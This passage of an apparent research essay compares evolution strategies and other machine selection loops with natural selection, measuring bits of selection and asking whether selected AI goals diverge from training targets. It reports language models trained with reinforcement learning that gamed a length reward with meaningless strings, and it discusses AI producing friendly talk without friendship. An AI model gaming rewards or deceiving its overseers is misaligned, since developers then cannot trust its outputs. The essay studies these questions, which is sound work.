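Qiu and colleagues applied the method to language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies per step. In one task, the models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The score of a model with 3 billion weights rose from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning method reached 32.5% with the same number of training evaluations. Averaged over seven models, the evolution strategy gained 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the best reinforcement learning method.

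Qiu and colleagues suggest that their small population may explain why their method needed less data than reinforcement learning, whereas Salimans and colleagues found the opposite. They assume that Salimans and colleagues used a population of 10,000, which is 333 times their own. With the better-supported figure of 1,440, the difference is 48-fold. The two groups also worked on very different problems, and Qiu and colleagues started from models that had already learned a great deal.

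In another experiment, they trained a model for 1,000 steps with a reward for short answers. At 30 copies per step, this took 30,000 evaluations. Models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes earned a high reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols, unless the researchers penalised them for moving too far from their original behaviour. Models trained with the evolution strategy did not do this even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues think this is because the strategy's updates favour weights that still score well after random changes, and tricks for gaming the reward usually stop working after such changes. They have not yet tested this explanation directly.

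### The run with a million copies

The main obstacle to larger populations was the amount of computing needed to add separate noise to every weight of every copy. Sarkar and colleagues reduced it by building each table of noise from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 256 × 256 weights, the simplest version needs 512 random numbers instead of 65,536. This made training with large populations about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights.

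They used the method to train a small language model from scratch, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The model had six layers and predicted text one character at a time. All the copies in a step worked on the same 16 pieces of text. The largest population fitted on a single graphics processor and reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a network trained by gradient descent on batches of the same size. A population of 2 did much worse.

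The largest run took about 180 times as many processor-hours as the gradient-trained network. The result shows that a very large population can extract more from a small amount of text, given enough computing power. It does not show that evolution strategies are better in general, because the two networks had different designs and the gradient-trained one used a basic form of gradient descent.

Sarkar and colleagues used smaller populations to improve existing models. For a model with 7 billion weights, they produced 8,192 answers to school mathematics problems at each of 260 updates, or about 2.1 million in total. They call these answers "generations", but the line of descent was only 260 steps long.

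### Why a million copies are not a million organisms

Animals in a population inherit different genes, and each can start its own line of descent. In an evolution strategy, all the copies come from one central model, differ only by newly added random noise, and have no offspring of their own. The program combines their noise into one update to the central model, discards the copies, and makes the next set from the updated model. After 1,000 updates there is a single line of descent with 1,000 steps, whether each step used 30 copies or a million.

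Rare improvements have much less effect in an evolution strategy than in a flask of bacteria. When one bacterium acquires a useful mutation, its descendants can spread until they replace the others. In an evolution strategy, if one copy in a million happens to do very well, its noise is only one of a million terms in the average, so the next centre moves very little towards it. Salimans and colleagues reduced the effect of such outliers further by using each copy's rank instead of its raw score. The method also can't keep two different solutions and improve them separately, so a minority of copies can't preserve one change until a second makes it useful, as a minority of cells in a flask can.

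The copies serve to measure a slope. If the noise is small, the fitness of a copy is approximately

F(θ + σε) ≈ F(θ) + σ(ε · ∇F),

where ∇F is the slope of fitness with respect to each weight. The update multiplies this by ε/σ and averages over the copies. The first term averages to zero, because the noise is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. The second averages to ∇F. The centre therefore moves uphill in fitness, just as gradient descent moves downhill in loss. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), a summary of the work by Salimans and colleagues, remarks that the method "resembles simple hill-climbing".

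With larger noise, the centre climbs the slope of the cloud's average fitness, which smooths over small bumps. Sarkar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the difference between this slope and the ordinary gradient disappears in very large networks. For a network with d weights, the noise has a total length of about σ√d. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the network grows, the copies stay so close to the centre that fitness is almost linear around it, and the update approaches the ordinary gradient. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit. Real runs need not meet these conditions exactly, and Qiu and colleagues think that smoothing helps to explain their results. Even with smoothing, the method updates only one model.

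Adding copies makes the estimate of the gradient more precise. If fitness is linear in the weights, and N copies measure it in a network with d weights, the part of the update that points along the true gradient is about 1/√(1 + d/N) of the update's length. With a million copies and a million weights, this is about 71%. With 30 copies and 7 billion weights, it is about one part in 15,000, so almost all of the update is random.

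Salimans and colleagues point out that the difficulty of the search depends on how many directions of change affect fitness, which may be far fewer than the number of weights. Random movement in the other directions does little harm. This may explain why 30 copies can be enough. Qiu and colleagues suggest that relatively few directions affect fitness in language models after their initial training. In the experiments by Sarkar and colleagues, a model that started from scratch needed a much larger population.

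Genetic algorithms keep separate lines of descent, but researchers have mostly used them on much smaller networks. Qiu and colleagues cite successful examples with up to about 4 million weights. They also cite a genetic algorithm that adjusted about 9.5 million weights of a language model and did worse than ordinary training. The 15 merged models in the archive have 7 billion weights each, but merging could only recombine weights that gradient descent had already produced.

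### Almost no learning between rounds

Most of these searches also lack an inner loop, which the claim about evolved goals requires. The table shows how many candidates each search has, whether they form separate lines of descent, and whether their weights change through learning between rounds.

| Search | Candidates at one time | Separate lines of descent | Learning between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
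| Mixing weights, Akiba and colleagues | 9 | no | none |
| Stacking layers, Akiba and colleagues | 128 | no | none |
| Merging language models, Abrantes and colleagues | 15 | yes | none |
| Six-generation experiment, Gilestro | 3 | yes | gradient descent on 450 examples |
| Simulated humanoid, Salimans and colleagues | probably 1,440 | no | none |
| Improving language models, Qiu and colleagues | 30 | no | none |
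| Training from scratch, Sarkar and colleagues | up to 1,048,576 | no | none |

Akiba and colleagues deliberately left out training so that they could score each candidate as soon as they had built it. In the evolution strategies, each copy's weights stay fixed while the program scores it. Qiu and colleagues also made every copy choose its most likely next word each time, so that differences in score came only from differences in weights. Weak forms of learning that leave the weights unchanged are still possible. A language model can adapt to information earlier in the text it is reading, and the network in the million-copy run carried a memory of that text from one update to the next.

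Gilestro observes that in earlier work on repeated merging, no line of models learned a new skill by training between merges. PopuLoRA, the experiment with teacher and student adapters, comes closer to the biological case because its adapters trained by gradient descent between rounds, but it had only eight adapters.

Each evaluation takes much less compute without the inner loop of training between rounds. Abrantes and colleagues completed 1,000 evaluations of merged language models in about a day on four processors, or about 6 processor-minutes each. The population-based training run on logic puzzles, which included that inner loop, used roughly 100 processor-minutes per evaluation, about 17 times as much. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different.

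## How much selection each loop applies

Population size is a poor guide to how much selection takes place. The largest evolution strategy averaged a million copies into one model, whereas AmoebaNet, the search for image-classifier designs, had only 100 networks but selected strongly among them. Comparing such loops requires a measure that ignores random deaths, like those in the daily transfer of *E. coli*, and applies to both cells and models.

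### Selection measured by rank

Put the members of a population in order of fitness, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If chance alone picked the parents, every rank would be equally likely. Let f(x) be the number of times more likely a parent is to come from rank x than it would be by chance. The *bits of selection* in one round are then

D = ∫₀¹ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If f is 1 everywhere, D is zero. If only the better half reproduces, f is 2 in the top half and 0 below it, and D is 1 bit. If only the top quarter reproduces, D is 2 bits.

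Many searches draw S members at random and make the fittest one the parent. The winner ranks below x only if all S members do, which has probability x^S. The density f is the slope of that curve, S·x^(S−1). Putting it into the formula gives

D = log₂ S + (S − 1) ∫₀¹ S x^(S−1) log₂ x dx.

The integral equals −1/(S ln 2), so

D = log₂ S − (S − 1)/(S ln 2).

The better of two members gives 0.28 bits, and the best of 25, which was AmoebaNet's rule, gives 3.26.

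Developers of language models use the same formula when they generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives an upper bound. The true figure is lower when the same outcome can turn up more than once. With two equally likely outcomes, for example, picking the best of any number of draws applies at most 1 bit of selection, although the formula's result grows without limit as the number of draws increases. Likewise, if half the networks in a population share one design and half share another, choosing between the designs applies at most 1 bit, even if 25 networks compete each time.

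Population size also limits how much selection one round can apply. A choice among N members applies at most log₂ N bits, and it reaches that maximum when a single member is the parent of the whole next generation. The limit is 5.3 bits for 40 members and 20 bits for a million, so a population 25,000 times as large raises it less than fourfold.

### Bits applied in machine searches

If each round of population-based training replaces the bottom fifth of the networks with copies of the top fifth, and each surviving network counts as its own parent, then f is 0 for the bottom fifth, 1 for the middle three fifths and 2 for the top fifth. Only the top fifth contributes to D, which is 0.2 × 2 × log₂ 2, or 0.4 bits per round. The run that trained image generators lasted 200 rounds, which would give a total of 80 bits.

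AmoebaNet's actual run lasted about 40 generations and, at 3.26 bits a generation, applied about 130 bits of selection. If it had trained its networks one at a time, it could have had 400 generations, which would have applied about 1,300 bits. Both totals are more than the 98 bits that an AmoebaNet description can hold.

The amount of selection can exceed the capacity of the description because much of that selection adds nothing new. Once a population has a good design, most mutations make it worse, and selection has to remove them in every generation. Selection also favours networks that did well by chance, and their offspring do not inherit that advantage.

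These totals are rough ceilings because they assume that scores measure fitness without noise, that members differ, and that offspring inherit the differences. If true quality and noise contribute equally to the spread of scores, and both follow a bell curve, picking the better of two applies only about 0.13 bits of selection for true quality, compared with 0.28 bits without noise.

The same method gives rough totals for other searches. The 2017 search for image classifiers repeatedly compared two random networks, copied the better one and deleted the worse. Each choice applies 0.28 bits of selection, so one turnover of the population applies about 0.6 bits per member, and a few turnovers apply only a few bits. The 82 replacements among eight language models trained on logic puzzles apply about 0.25 bits each, or 20 in all. Akiba and colleagues used CMA-ES to find recipes for merging models,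 with nine recipes competing in each generation. The usual CMA-ES rule gives the best recipe about half the weight in setting the centre of the next generation, divides the rest among the next three and ignores the other five. This applies about 1.5 bits a generation, or 160 over the whole search.

D is undefined for the simpler evolution strategies. They move the centre away from low-scoring copies as well as towards high-scoring ones, so f would be negative at some ranks.

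### How fast natural selection can add information

Biologists disagree about how many bits natural selection can add to a species in a generation. The older view starts from the spread of a single gene variant. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts how J. B. S. Haldane showed that the number of deaths needed to spread a variant through a population does not depend on the strength of selection. Motoo Kimura later pointed out that this number measures the information gained. If one member in 1,024 carries the variant, its share has to double ten times before everyone has it, which is a gain of 10 bits whether it takes ten generations or a thousand. This holds for asexual populations but not when parents mix their genes.

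Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit, first derived in 1995, that is meant to cover sexual species too. If each pair of parents has n offspring on average, the long-run gain is at most about

log₂(n/2) bits per generation.

If the population is to stay the same size, a pair with four offspring must lose two of them, which allows selection to add up to 1 bit of information per generation. A pair with 16 could gain 3 bits. Worden counts information in traits rather than in DNA, so a species that goes from an equal mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue eyes gains 1 bit. All traits share the limit, so any one organ would gain only a fraction of a bit per generation.

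The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999, in *Rate of information acquisition by a species subject to natural selection*. In MacKay's model, a genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. The population gains up to about 1 bit a generation with mutation alone, and on the order of √G bits with sexual reproduction. In a random population, the number of good sites varies between individuals by about √G, so removing the worse half raises the average by a similar amount. Mixing the survivors' genes restores the variation, so the next generation can repeat the gain. Worden puts G at about 10⁸ for humans, which makes MacKay's rate up to 10,000 bits a generation.

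Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, imagines a prisoner who can send messages only by breeding flies and releasing them. An accomplice outside catches one fly and reads its genome. The information that selection has put into the genome is the length of the message that one fly can carry. If a share p of L sites are good, and p is close to one half, this comes to about

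I = (2/ln 2) × L × (p − ½)².

With 10⁸ sites, the first generation of MacKay's model adds about 4,000 good sites. That raises p from 50% to only 50.004%, a gain of 0.46 bits by Watkins's measure. But the information grows with the square of the shift in p, so it reaches about 46 bits after 10 generations and 4,600 after 100, if the population is large enough for drift not to matter. MacKay's count of good sites overstates the early gains, but in the second generation the population still gains more than Worden's limit of 1 bit per generation.

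Worden's main objection is that fitness does not add up in this way. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if a single enzyme fails, so the effects of genes multiply, and one zero makes the product zero. Multiplication alone is not enough to defend the limit, because the logarithms of independent factors add, and selection by rank works the same way on a number and on its logarithm. The objection is stronger when the value of one gene depends on others, which is common in living things. But genetic studies have found many traits that depend on large numbers of genes with small effects, and for these MacKay's assumption is more reasonable.

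Worden also gives the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. It evolves in ten stages, each worth 4 bits and a 2% advantage. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread through half the population, so the organ takes about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits a generation. But the stages in this example must evolve one after another. When ten changes are each useful on their own, a sexual population can spread them all at once and combine them in the same individuals.

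Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* ran into the same problem. Yudkowsky argued that mammals apply about 1 bit of selection a generation and make about one copying error per 10⁸ letters of DNA, so selection could protect at most 10⁸ letters, or 25 megabytes, from decay. His simulation of a sexual population did not fit the argument. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount selection could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but kept the view that species gain about a bit a generation, because nobody observes them gaining thousands.

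Watkins's analysis gives the same inverse-square rule. If u is the mutation rate per site, a sexual population can maintain information of the order of 1/u², while an asexual population of size N can maintain only about (log N)/u. The sexual population can do this only if it has more than about 1/(4u) members. At the human mutation rate that is about 19 million, roughly a thousand times the effective size of the human population.

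### A proven bound

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a bound that covers populations with and without sex. They compare the states a population could reach under selection with those it could reach by drift and mutation alone, and measure the difference in bits. In one generation, this information can grow by at most

k × N × D.

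N is the population size, and k is the number of parents that selection picks per offspring, which is one without sexual reproduction and up to two with it. Their "cost of selection" is the same quantity as D, with genetic types in place of ranks. The factor N appears because a new generation of N offspring requires N choices of parent, and selection shifts each choice by D bits.

A population rarely gets the full benefit of that factor. Suppose a breeder wants one particular animal out of 100 to become the ancestor of the whole later population. Letting only that animal reproduce achieves this in one generation, but it uses log₂ 100, or 6.6, bits of D to gain 6.6 bits. Giving the animal and its descendants a slight advantage over many generations makes the outcome only a little more likely, but can gain up to 100 bits for each bit of D. Strong selection is wasteful because it also forces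 the population to take an unusually fast route, which leaves no trace in the final genomes.

The 80 bits for population-based training are therefore not a strict upper limit. For 45 networks, the proven bound would be 45 times as high, or 3,600 bits. But doubling the share of a fifth of the population in one round is strong selection, so the real gain is probably much closer to 80 bits.

At the other extreme, slow evolution in the *E. coli* flasks needed very little D. Ronald Fisher showed that selection raises average fitness in each generation by the variance in fitness. The 70% rise in growth rate over 50,000 generations therefore implies a total D of only about 0.3 bits in one population, not counting the selection that removed harmful mutations. One AmoebaNet generation applied ten times as much. Adding up D understates the effect of selection in the flasks, because the same small differences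 persisted for hundreds of generations and their effects compounded. With an effective population size in the low tens of millions, the bound would allow several million bits. The bound rules out very little here, because that is most of what the bacterial genome can hold.

The estimate for the human line since the split from chimpanzees depends heavily on this factor. Worden's example gives 0.03 bits a generation, and the limit for a pair with four offspring is 1 bit. Over 180,000 to 350,000 generations, these rates add up to between about 5,000 and 350,000 bits. Hledík and colleagues also consider a D of 0.03, in a sexual population with an effective size of 10,000, but their bound multiplies it by 20,000. That allows 600 bits a generation, or between 110 and 210 million bits since the split. They doubt that evolution achieved this rate, because some selection was probably strong and changing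 conditions may have reversed earlier gains. MacKay's 10,000 bits a generation would fill a genome of 10⁸ bits in about 10,000 generations, so that rate can't have lasted the whole period.

Worden concludes from the lower rates that most of the human brain's design is much older than humans. Animals have had brains for about 100 million generations, so at a tenth of a bit per generation, selection could have put 10 million bits into brain design. The rapid growth of the human brain took about 2 million years. Worden counts this as 10,000 generations, which would make each one 200 years long. At 25 years per generation it is 80,000 generations, and the same rate gives 8,000 bits, less than 0.1% of the total. The argument depends on Worden's limit, and it fails if selection came anywhere near the proven bound.

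### Drift in small populations

Genetic drift limits how small an advantage selection can act on. Selection barely affects a variant whose advantage, s, is much smaller than about 1/(2Nₑ), where Nₑ is the effective population size. For a new variant in a species with two copies of each gene, Kimura's formula gives the chance that it spreads to everyone, relative to a variant with no effect, as about

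4Nₑs / (1 − e^(−4Nₑs)).

An advantage of 1/(2Nₑ) makes a variant 2.3 times as likely to spread as a neutral one. A tenth of that advantage makes it only 1.1 times as likely, and ten times the advantage makes it 20 times as likely. *Molecular Population Genetics* and *The Case for Junk DNA* both put the threshold at 1/Nₑ rather than 1/(2Nₑ). This twofold difference matters little because the likelihood of spreading rises gradually with the advantage.

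The threshold, 1/(2Nₑ), is 0.005% for 10,000 humans and 1.25% for 40 models, which is 250 times as large. An advantage of 0.1% is 20 times the human threshold but less than a tenth of the threshold for the models, so a mutation with that advantage would spread or vanish among the models almost entirely by chance.

"Advantage" here means extra offspring, not a higher score. A programmer can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in offspring by selecting more strongly, but this also magnifies the effect of luck. Suppose a search replaced all 100 members at once and chose each parent as the best of 25, but the scores were pure noise. Two offspring would then have the same parent about 13% of the time, compared with 1% under random choice. The effective population size would be about 8, and the threshold about 6%. Hledík and colleagues note a similar trade-off in breeding,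 where selection beyond a certain strength speeds up the immediate response but reduces the long-term one because it uses up genetic variety.

Drift limits selection on single changes more than it limits selection on whole traits. Hledík and colleagues simulated a sexual population of 40 with 1,000 sites, where the better variant at each site raised fitness by 1%. That is just below the threshold, so selection had only a weak effect at each site, and the better variant was present at about two thirds of the sites instead of half. Each site held 0.088 bits of information, but together they held 88 bits. Maintaining them required only 0.0012 bits of D a generation. The population mixed its genes freely and evolved for 5,000 generations before the researchers began measuring. By contrast, population-based training typically has a few hundred rounds or fewer, and a copy has only one parent.

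Comparisons between species broadly support the idea that selection is less effective in small populations. *Half a Century of Controversy* (2024) reports that stretches of DNA that regulate genes have stayed similar among rodents, which have large effective populations, but have decayed quickly in primates, which have small ones. Lewin and Eyre-Walker looked for the same pattern across many species by comparing genetic differences that change proteins with differences that do not, since weak selection lets more of the first kind persist. They found a significant relationship with effective population size only after accounting for how species reproduce. Together, the two factors explained about a quarter of the variation. Asexual species carried relatively more protein-changing differences, as expected if selection works less well without sex.

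### The loops side by side

The size of a heritable description can also overstate how much information selection created. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) starts from an estimate that selection preserves at least 7% of the human genome. At two bits per preserved letter, that is 49 megabytes, or the text of about 80 books. Peck and Waxman argue that this method is unreliable because selection may now preserve letters it did not originally favor. In a model where the effect of every letter depends on all the others, a random genome of 5 million letters gains only about 17 useful mutations before any further single change is harmful. All 5 million letters then appear to be under selection, although nearly all of them are still random.

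The table gives the size of each description as storage capacity, at two bits per letter of DNA and 32 bits per number. Bits applied are the sum of D along one line of descent. Where a method's exact selection rule is unclear, the figure is calculated as if copies of the best members replaced an equal number of the worst. The AutoML-Zero figure is calculated as if each parent was the best of ten, which contributes about 2 bits. The figure for the Darwin Gödel Machine is the most that choices from a growing archive could contribute. The two animal rows use the range of 0.03 to 1 bit per generation.

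| Loop | Population | Generations | Evaluations or lives | Heritable description | Bits applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, one flask | 3–5×10⁸ cells | 82,500 | about 4×10¹² | 9×10⁶ bits | about 0.3 in the first 50,000 generations |
| Human line since the chimpanzee split | effective size 10,000–20,000 | 180,000–350,000 | about 10¹¹ | 6×10⁹ bits | 5,000–350,000 |
| Animals since the first neurons | about 10²¹ | 10⁸–10¹⁰ | about 10³⁰ | varies by species | 3×10⁶–10¹⁰ |
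| Population-based training, image generation | 45 | up to 200 | 9,000 | 64 bits of settings, plus trained weights | 80 |
| Population-based training, Atari | 80 | up to 25–250 | 2,000–20,000 | 96 bits of settings, plus trained weights | 10–100 |
| Population-based training, grid worlds | 30 | up to 100 | 3,000 | settings and trained weights | 50 |
| Population-based training, pole balancing | 500 | up to 30 | 15,000 | 96 bits of settings, plus trained weights | 12 |
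| Language models, logic puzzles | 8 | up to about 165 | 1,300 | about 1,800 bits of settings, plus trained weights | 20 |
| Language models, programming | 4 teachers, 4 students | up to 20 | 800 contests | adapters of tens of megabytes | 10 |
| Image classifiers, 2017 | 1,000 | perhaps a few turnovers | thousands | architecture, settings and up to 1.7×10⁸ bits of weights | a few |
| AmoebaNet | 100 | about 40 | 20,000 | 98 bits | 130 |
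| AutoML-Zero, largest runs | 10,000 groups of 100 | up to 2×10⁷ | up to about 10¹³ | a short program | up to 4×10⁷ |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 1, growing to at most 81 | up to 40 | 80 | the agent's code | under 200 |
| Recipes for merging models | 9 | 111 | 1,000 | 192 bits | 160 |
| Archive of merged models | 15 | up to 67 turnovers | 1,000 | 7 billion weights | under 4 per choice of parent |
| Evolution strategies on language models | 30 copies | 1,000 in one run | 30,000 | up to 8 billion weights | undefined |

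The effective human population is only a few hundred times as large as the set of 45 image-generating networks. The human line has gone through at least 900 times as many generations, and selection has applied between about 70 and 4,400 times as many bits to it. The number of human lives is about 10 million times the number of network evaluations. Selection therefore applied about one bit for every 110 evaluations, compared with at most one bit for every 300,000 lives.

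Searches that pass on only a few settings or an architecture differ even more from biology in the size of the description they pass on. The human genome is about 60 million times larger than AmoebaNet's description. Passing on trained weights closes much of this gap in storage, but in the 2017 search, selection contributed only a few bits along the best network's line of descent.

AutoML-Zero is the exception by most measures. At 2 bits a step, its largest runs may have applied over a hundred times as much selection as the highest figure for humans.

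## What makes evolved goals differ from fitness

The largest AutoML-Zero runs may have applied more selection than human evolution did, but the programs they produced had no goals. So a lot of selection is not enough to produce goals that differ from fitness. Hunger and the accompanying taste for sugar meet all the conditions.

### Five conditions

1. The heritable description can shape internal reward. Genes build taste receptors and connect them to the brain's reward system, so a mutation can change how good sugar tastes.
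2. The learner learns a great deal from that reward. A child learns where the biscuits are and how to open the tin, and no gene contains either fact.
3. Selection acts only on fitness, and rarely. It depends on how many descendants a person leaves, whatever the person's reasons for eating.
4. Selection is strong enough to build useful drives. An animal that never felt hungry would starve, so mutations with that effect don't last.
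5. Circumstances then change faster than selection can correct the drives. Sugar was scarce for most of human history and is now cheap.

Selection could in principle have produced a desire for good nutrition instead of a taste for sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that the taste was much easier to evolve. For the desire, genes would have had to supply a concept of health, knowledge of which foods are healthy, and a link from that knowledge to appetite. Animals also had to eat long before any of them could understand nutrition. Squirrels likewise hoard nuts without planning for winter, and the few existing studies suggest that they fail to recover 70% or more of what they hide.

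Selection also could not favor eating honey for its energy over eating it for its taste. Sweet food was usually nourishing, so people with either motive would have left about as many children. Nor does natural selection correct an animal that is learning the wrong thing during its life, as Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023).

Drives can misfire even in animals that learn little. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that researchers have made silent. Learning adds the ability to pursue a reward by new means, which is how people came to refine sugar and put it in drinks. Researchers disagree about how much of human behaviour comes from learning. In an answer to *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), Byrnes said that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including its reward function.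 He said that Steven Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby give lifetime learning less weight. On their view, built-in mechanisms matter more.

Human goals differed from fitness even before circumstances changed, because people wanted sweet food and sex rather than copies of their genes. After the change, that difference began to reduce their fitness. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, fewer than three generations ago at 25 years each. At 0.03 to 1 bit per generation, that is enough time for at most 3 bits of selection.

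People caused that change themselves. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes describes how people invented ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control, which gave them options their ancestors never had. A species that learns a lot is therefore more likely to change its circumstances faster than selection can adapt it. Jan Kulveit, a critic of Pope's argument, observes that evolution kept brains mostly in line with fitness in every other species.

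### Why "strong enough" is a range

If selection is too weak, mutation and drift degrade a drive as fast as selection builds it. Stronger selection builds better drives, but given enough time it also corrects those that no longer serve fitness.

A simple model shows both effects. Suppose that changing circumstances move the best setting of a drive by v each generation, and that selection closes a share c of the gap g between the actual setting and the best one. The gap in the next generation is then

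g′ = (1 − c)g + v,

and it settles at v/c. If the best setting moves by one unit a generation, selection that closes 1% of the gap leaves the drive 100 units behind, while selection that closes 10% leaves it only 10 units behind. At the other extreme, when c is close to zero, selection would never have built the drive. Divergence therefore requires selection within a range, and the top of that range depends on how fast circumstances change.

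Natural selection could eventually reduce the gap that contraception creates between people's desires and reproduction, but it can be slow. Suppose a gene variant made people want children more, and its carriers had 10% more children as a result. If 1% of people had the variant at first, it would need about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to reach half the population.

More selection cannot act on a difference that never affects fitness. In the maze where every door is red, a million more generations would not favour agents that seek doors over agents that seek red things. Selection can favour one kind only if the two sometimes get different scores while it is still running.

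*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay by a critic of the analogy with AI, gives two reasons why even strong selection may produce goals that differ from fitness. A genome can't reliably instil a goal as abstract as spreading one's genes in adults who could have grown up in any environment. A stronger desire to reproduce may also be a disadvantage, because it leaves less time for maintaining a community or learning about the world. The essay suggests that imperfect drives helped people build industrial civilisation, which increased the population enormously. One reader objected that nobody can test this, whereas birth rates are measurable and well below what people could achieve. The author conceded that the argument about civilisation was the most speculative in the essay.

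The essay also points out that nobody knows how much selection acted on this particular trait. Human desires may differ from fitness because selection for a closer match was weak, or because no genome near the human one would have produced a much better match. The second explanation would have little relevance to a method that selects weights directly.

### Is fitness a target at all?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala rejects the idea that evolution aimed at fitness and missed. Sotala imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and has 100 moths, in which 60% of the copies of the relevant gene are the light version. All 36 of the palest moths breed, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones. If each contributes a hundred gene copies to the next generation, the light version has a fitness of 45 and the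 dark version 32.5, and the light version's share rises to 67.5%. The breeder was selecting for pale moths, and the two fitness figures only measure how strong that selection was.

The same equations apply when birds do the selecting. In England, predation by birds favoured light moths until factory soot blackened some cities, then dark moths, then light ones again once the air was cleaner. Selection in some bacteria runs in a cycle. Cells that make a toxin and its antidote kill their rivals and take over. Making the toxin then wastes energy, and once cells stop making it, so does making the antidote, until the population has lost both and the toxin works again. Sotala concludes that evolution selects for different traits at different times and has no constant target that the resulting minds could share.

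Sotala also argues that people still want what selection made them want, including separate desires for sex, for children, and to protect children. People limited their families through infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception, and foragers had smaller families than farmers. On this view, families are smaller today partly because people have always limited them when children were a burden. An AI system that developers trained consistently for one thing might stay closer to it than humans did to the shifting mixture of things that selection favored.

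One commenter replied that the traits did not change at random. Dark moths became more common because they survived better amid soot, so survival and reproduction explain every reversal, while a preference for one colour does not. The commenter compared this to a program that learns Go by playing itself. Its best tactics change as its opponents improve, but it is always learning to win. The commenter agreed that human drives are old, but said the argument had always depended on old drives having new effects, not on new drives. This applies especially to abstract drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, which existed long before anyone could eradicate smallpox and later led people to do things no ancestor had done.

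In reply, Sotala accepts that a drive continues to operate even when its consequences no longer match what selection favoured, but thinks the human record doesn't support the stronger claim that evolved or trained behaviour will by default become unrecognisable. The five conditions depend only on the weaker claim. Sotala's point about shifting targets also applies less to the machine loops, where a programmer usually chooses one score and keeps it for the whole run.

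A further objection, from *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023), is that humans are enormously successful when measured by the number of copies of their genes. This counts against the idea that a divergence between goals and fitness must be disastrous for fitness. But a drive can serve fitness well for a long time without being a desire for fitness, so population size doesn't show what people want.

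### Checking the machine loops

In the table, "lost" means that offspring do not inherit what their parents learned.

| Loop | Can inheritance change the reward? | Learning between rounds | What selection acts on | What selection could build | Change in circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection on humans | yes | about 1.2 billion brain updates, mostly lost | descendants | hunger, sexual desire | faster than selection |
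| Population-based training, translation | no | 2,000 steps, inherited | translation score | schedules for four settings | none |
| Population-based training, Atari | one setting | 1–10 million game steps, inherited | game score | schedules for three settings | none |
| PopuLoRA's teachers and students | no | 10 steps, inherited | rating from contests | little in five turnovers | opponents change |
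| AmoebaNet | no | a training run, lost | accuracy | the wiring of two modules | new photographs after the search |
| AutoML-Zero | the whole learning rule | a short run, lost | accuracy | a learning program | larger images after the search |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | instructions, but not the model's weights | no change in weights | problems solved | tools and procedures | none |
| Merging language models | only by mixing whole models | none | test score | a recipe or a new mixture | none |
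| Evolution strategies | through the weights | none | score of each copy | changes to one model | none |

None of these methods meets every condition. Population-based training comes close on Atari, because one of the settings it adjusts is the weight on an intrinsic reward. But each copy inherits trained network weights, so any goals that gradient descent has produced pass to the offspring without selection having to rebuild them. AmoebaNet discards what its networks learn, just as an animal's learning disappears when it dies, but its programmers fixed the loss function. AutoML-Zero could alter the entire learning rule, but its programs only labelled images and had no lasting goals.

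The networks in the Baldwinian version of the simulated cheetah were more like animals, because their offspring did not inherit what they had learned. But they all had the same reward for running correctly, so selection could not produce a substitute for it. A few small experiments do evolve the reward itself.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* says it would be reasonable to expect failure if developers tried to control an AI system's goals only through its architecture and hyperparameters, "but nobody is trying to do this". AmoebaNet and population-based training do select architectures and hyperparameters, though they select for higher scores. If the essay is right, such methods are poor tools for giving a model particular goals, and its goals would come mainly from the training inside the selection loop.

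In another respect, the machine loops are more like breeding than natural selection. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares ordinary training to breeding because developers choose both the data and the reward, as breeders choose which dogs reproduce and where they live. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves, and seeing a human face triggers a strong release of the hormone oxytocin in them. The comparison fits population methods even better, since they keep and copy whole models. A programmer can test the survivors in new circumstances before using them and change the score if they misbehave, neither of which happens in nature. But breeding an animal to behave well in one setting doesn't establish how it would behave with far more power, and the essay acknowledges that a vastly intelligent dog might build a world full of ideal owners, with no place for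 actual humans.

Even a loop that met all five conditions would probably not produce human drives. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares say they would not expect even evolution to produce those drives again if it restarted from something like a jellyfish. They think people care about friends partly because the genome is small. Looking friendly was useful, and genes for real friendship were a simpler way to achieve that than a complete guide to deception. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, and the weights can hold vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it could produce friendly talk without friendship. This explanation of friendship is a hypothesis, but it suggests that the size of the heritable description affects which goals evolve as well as whether they differ from fitness.

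### Pope's argument

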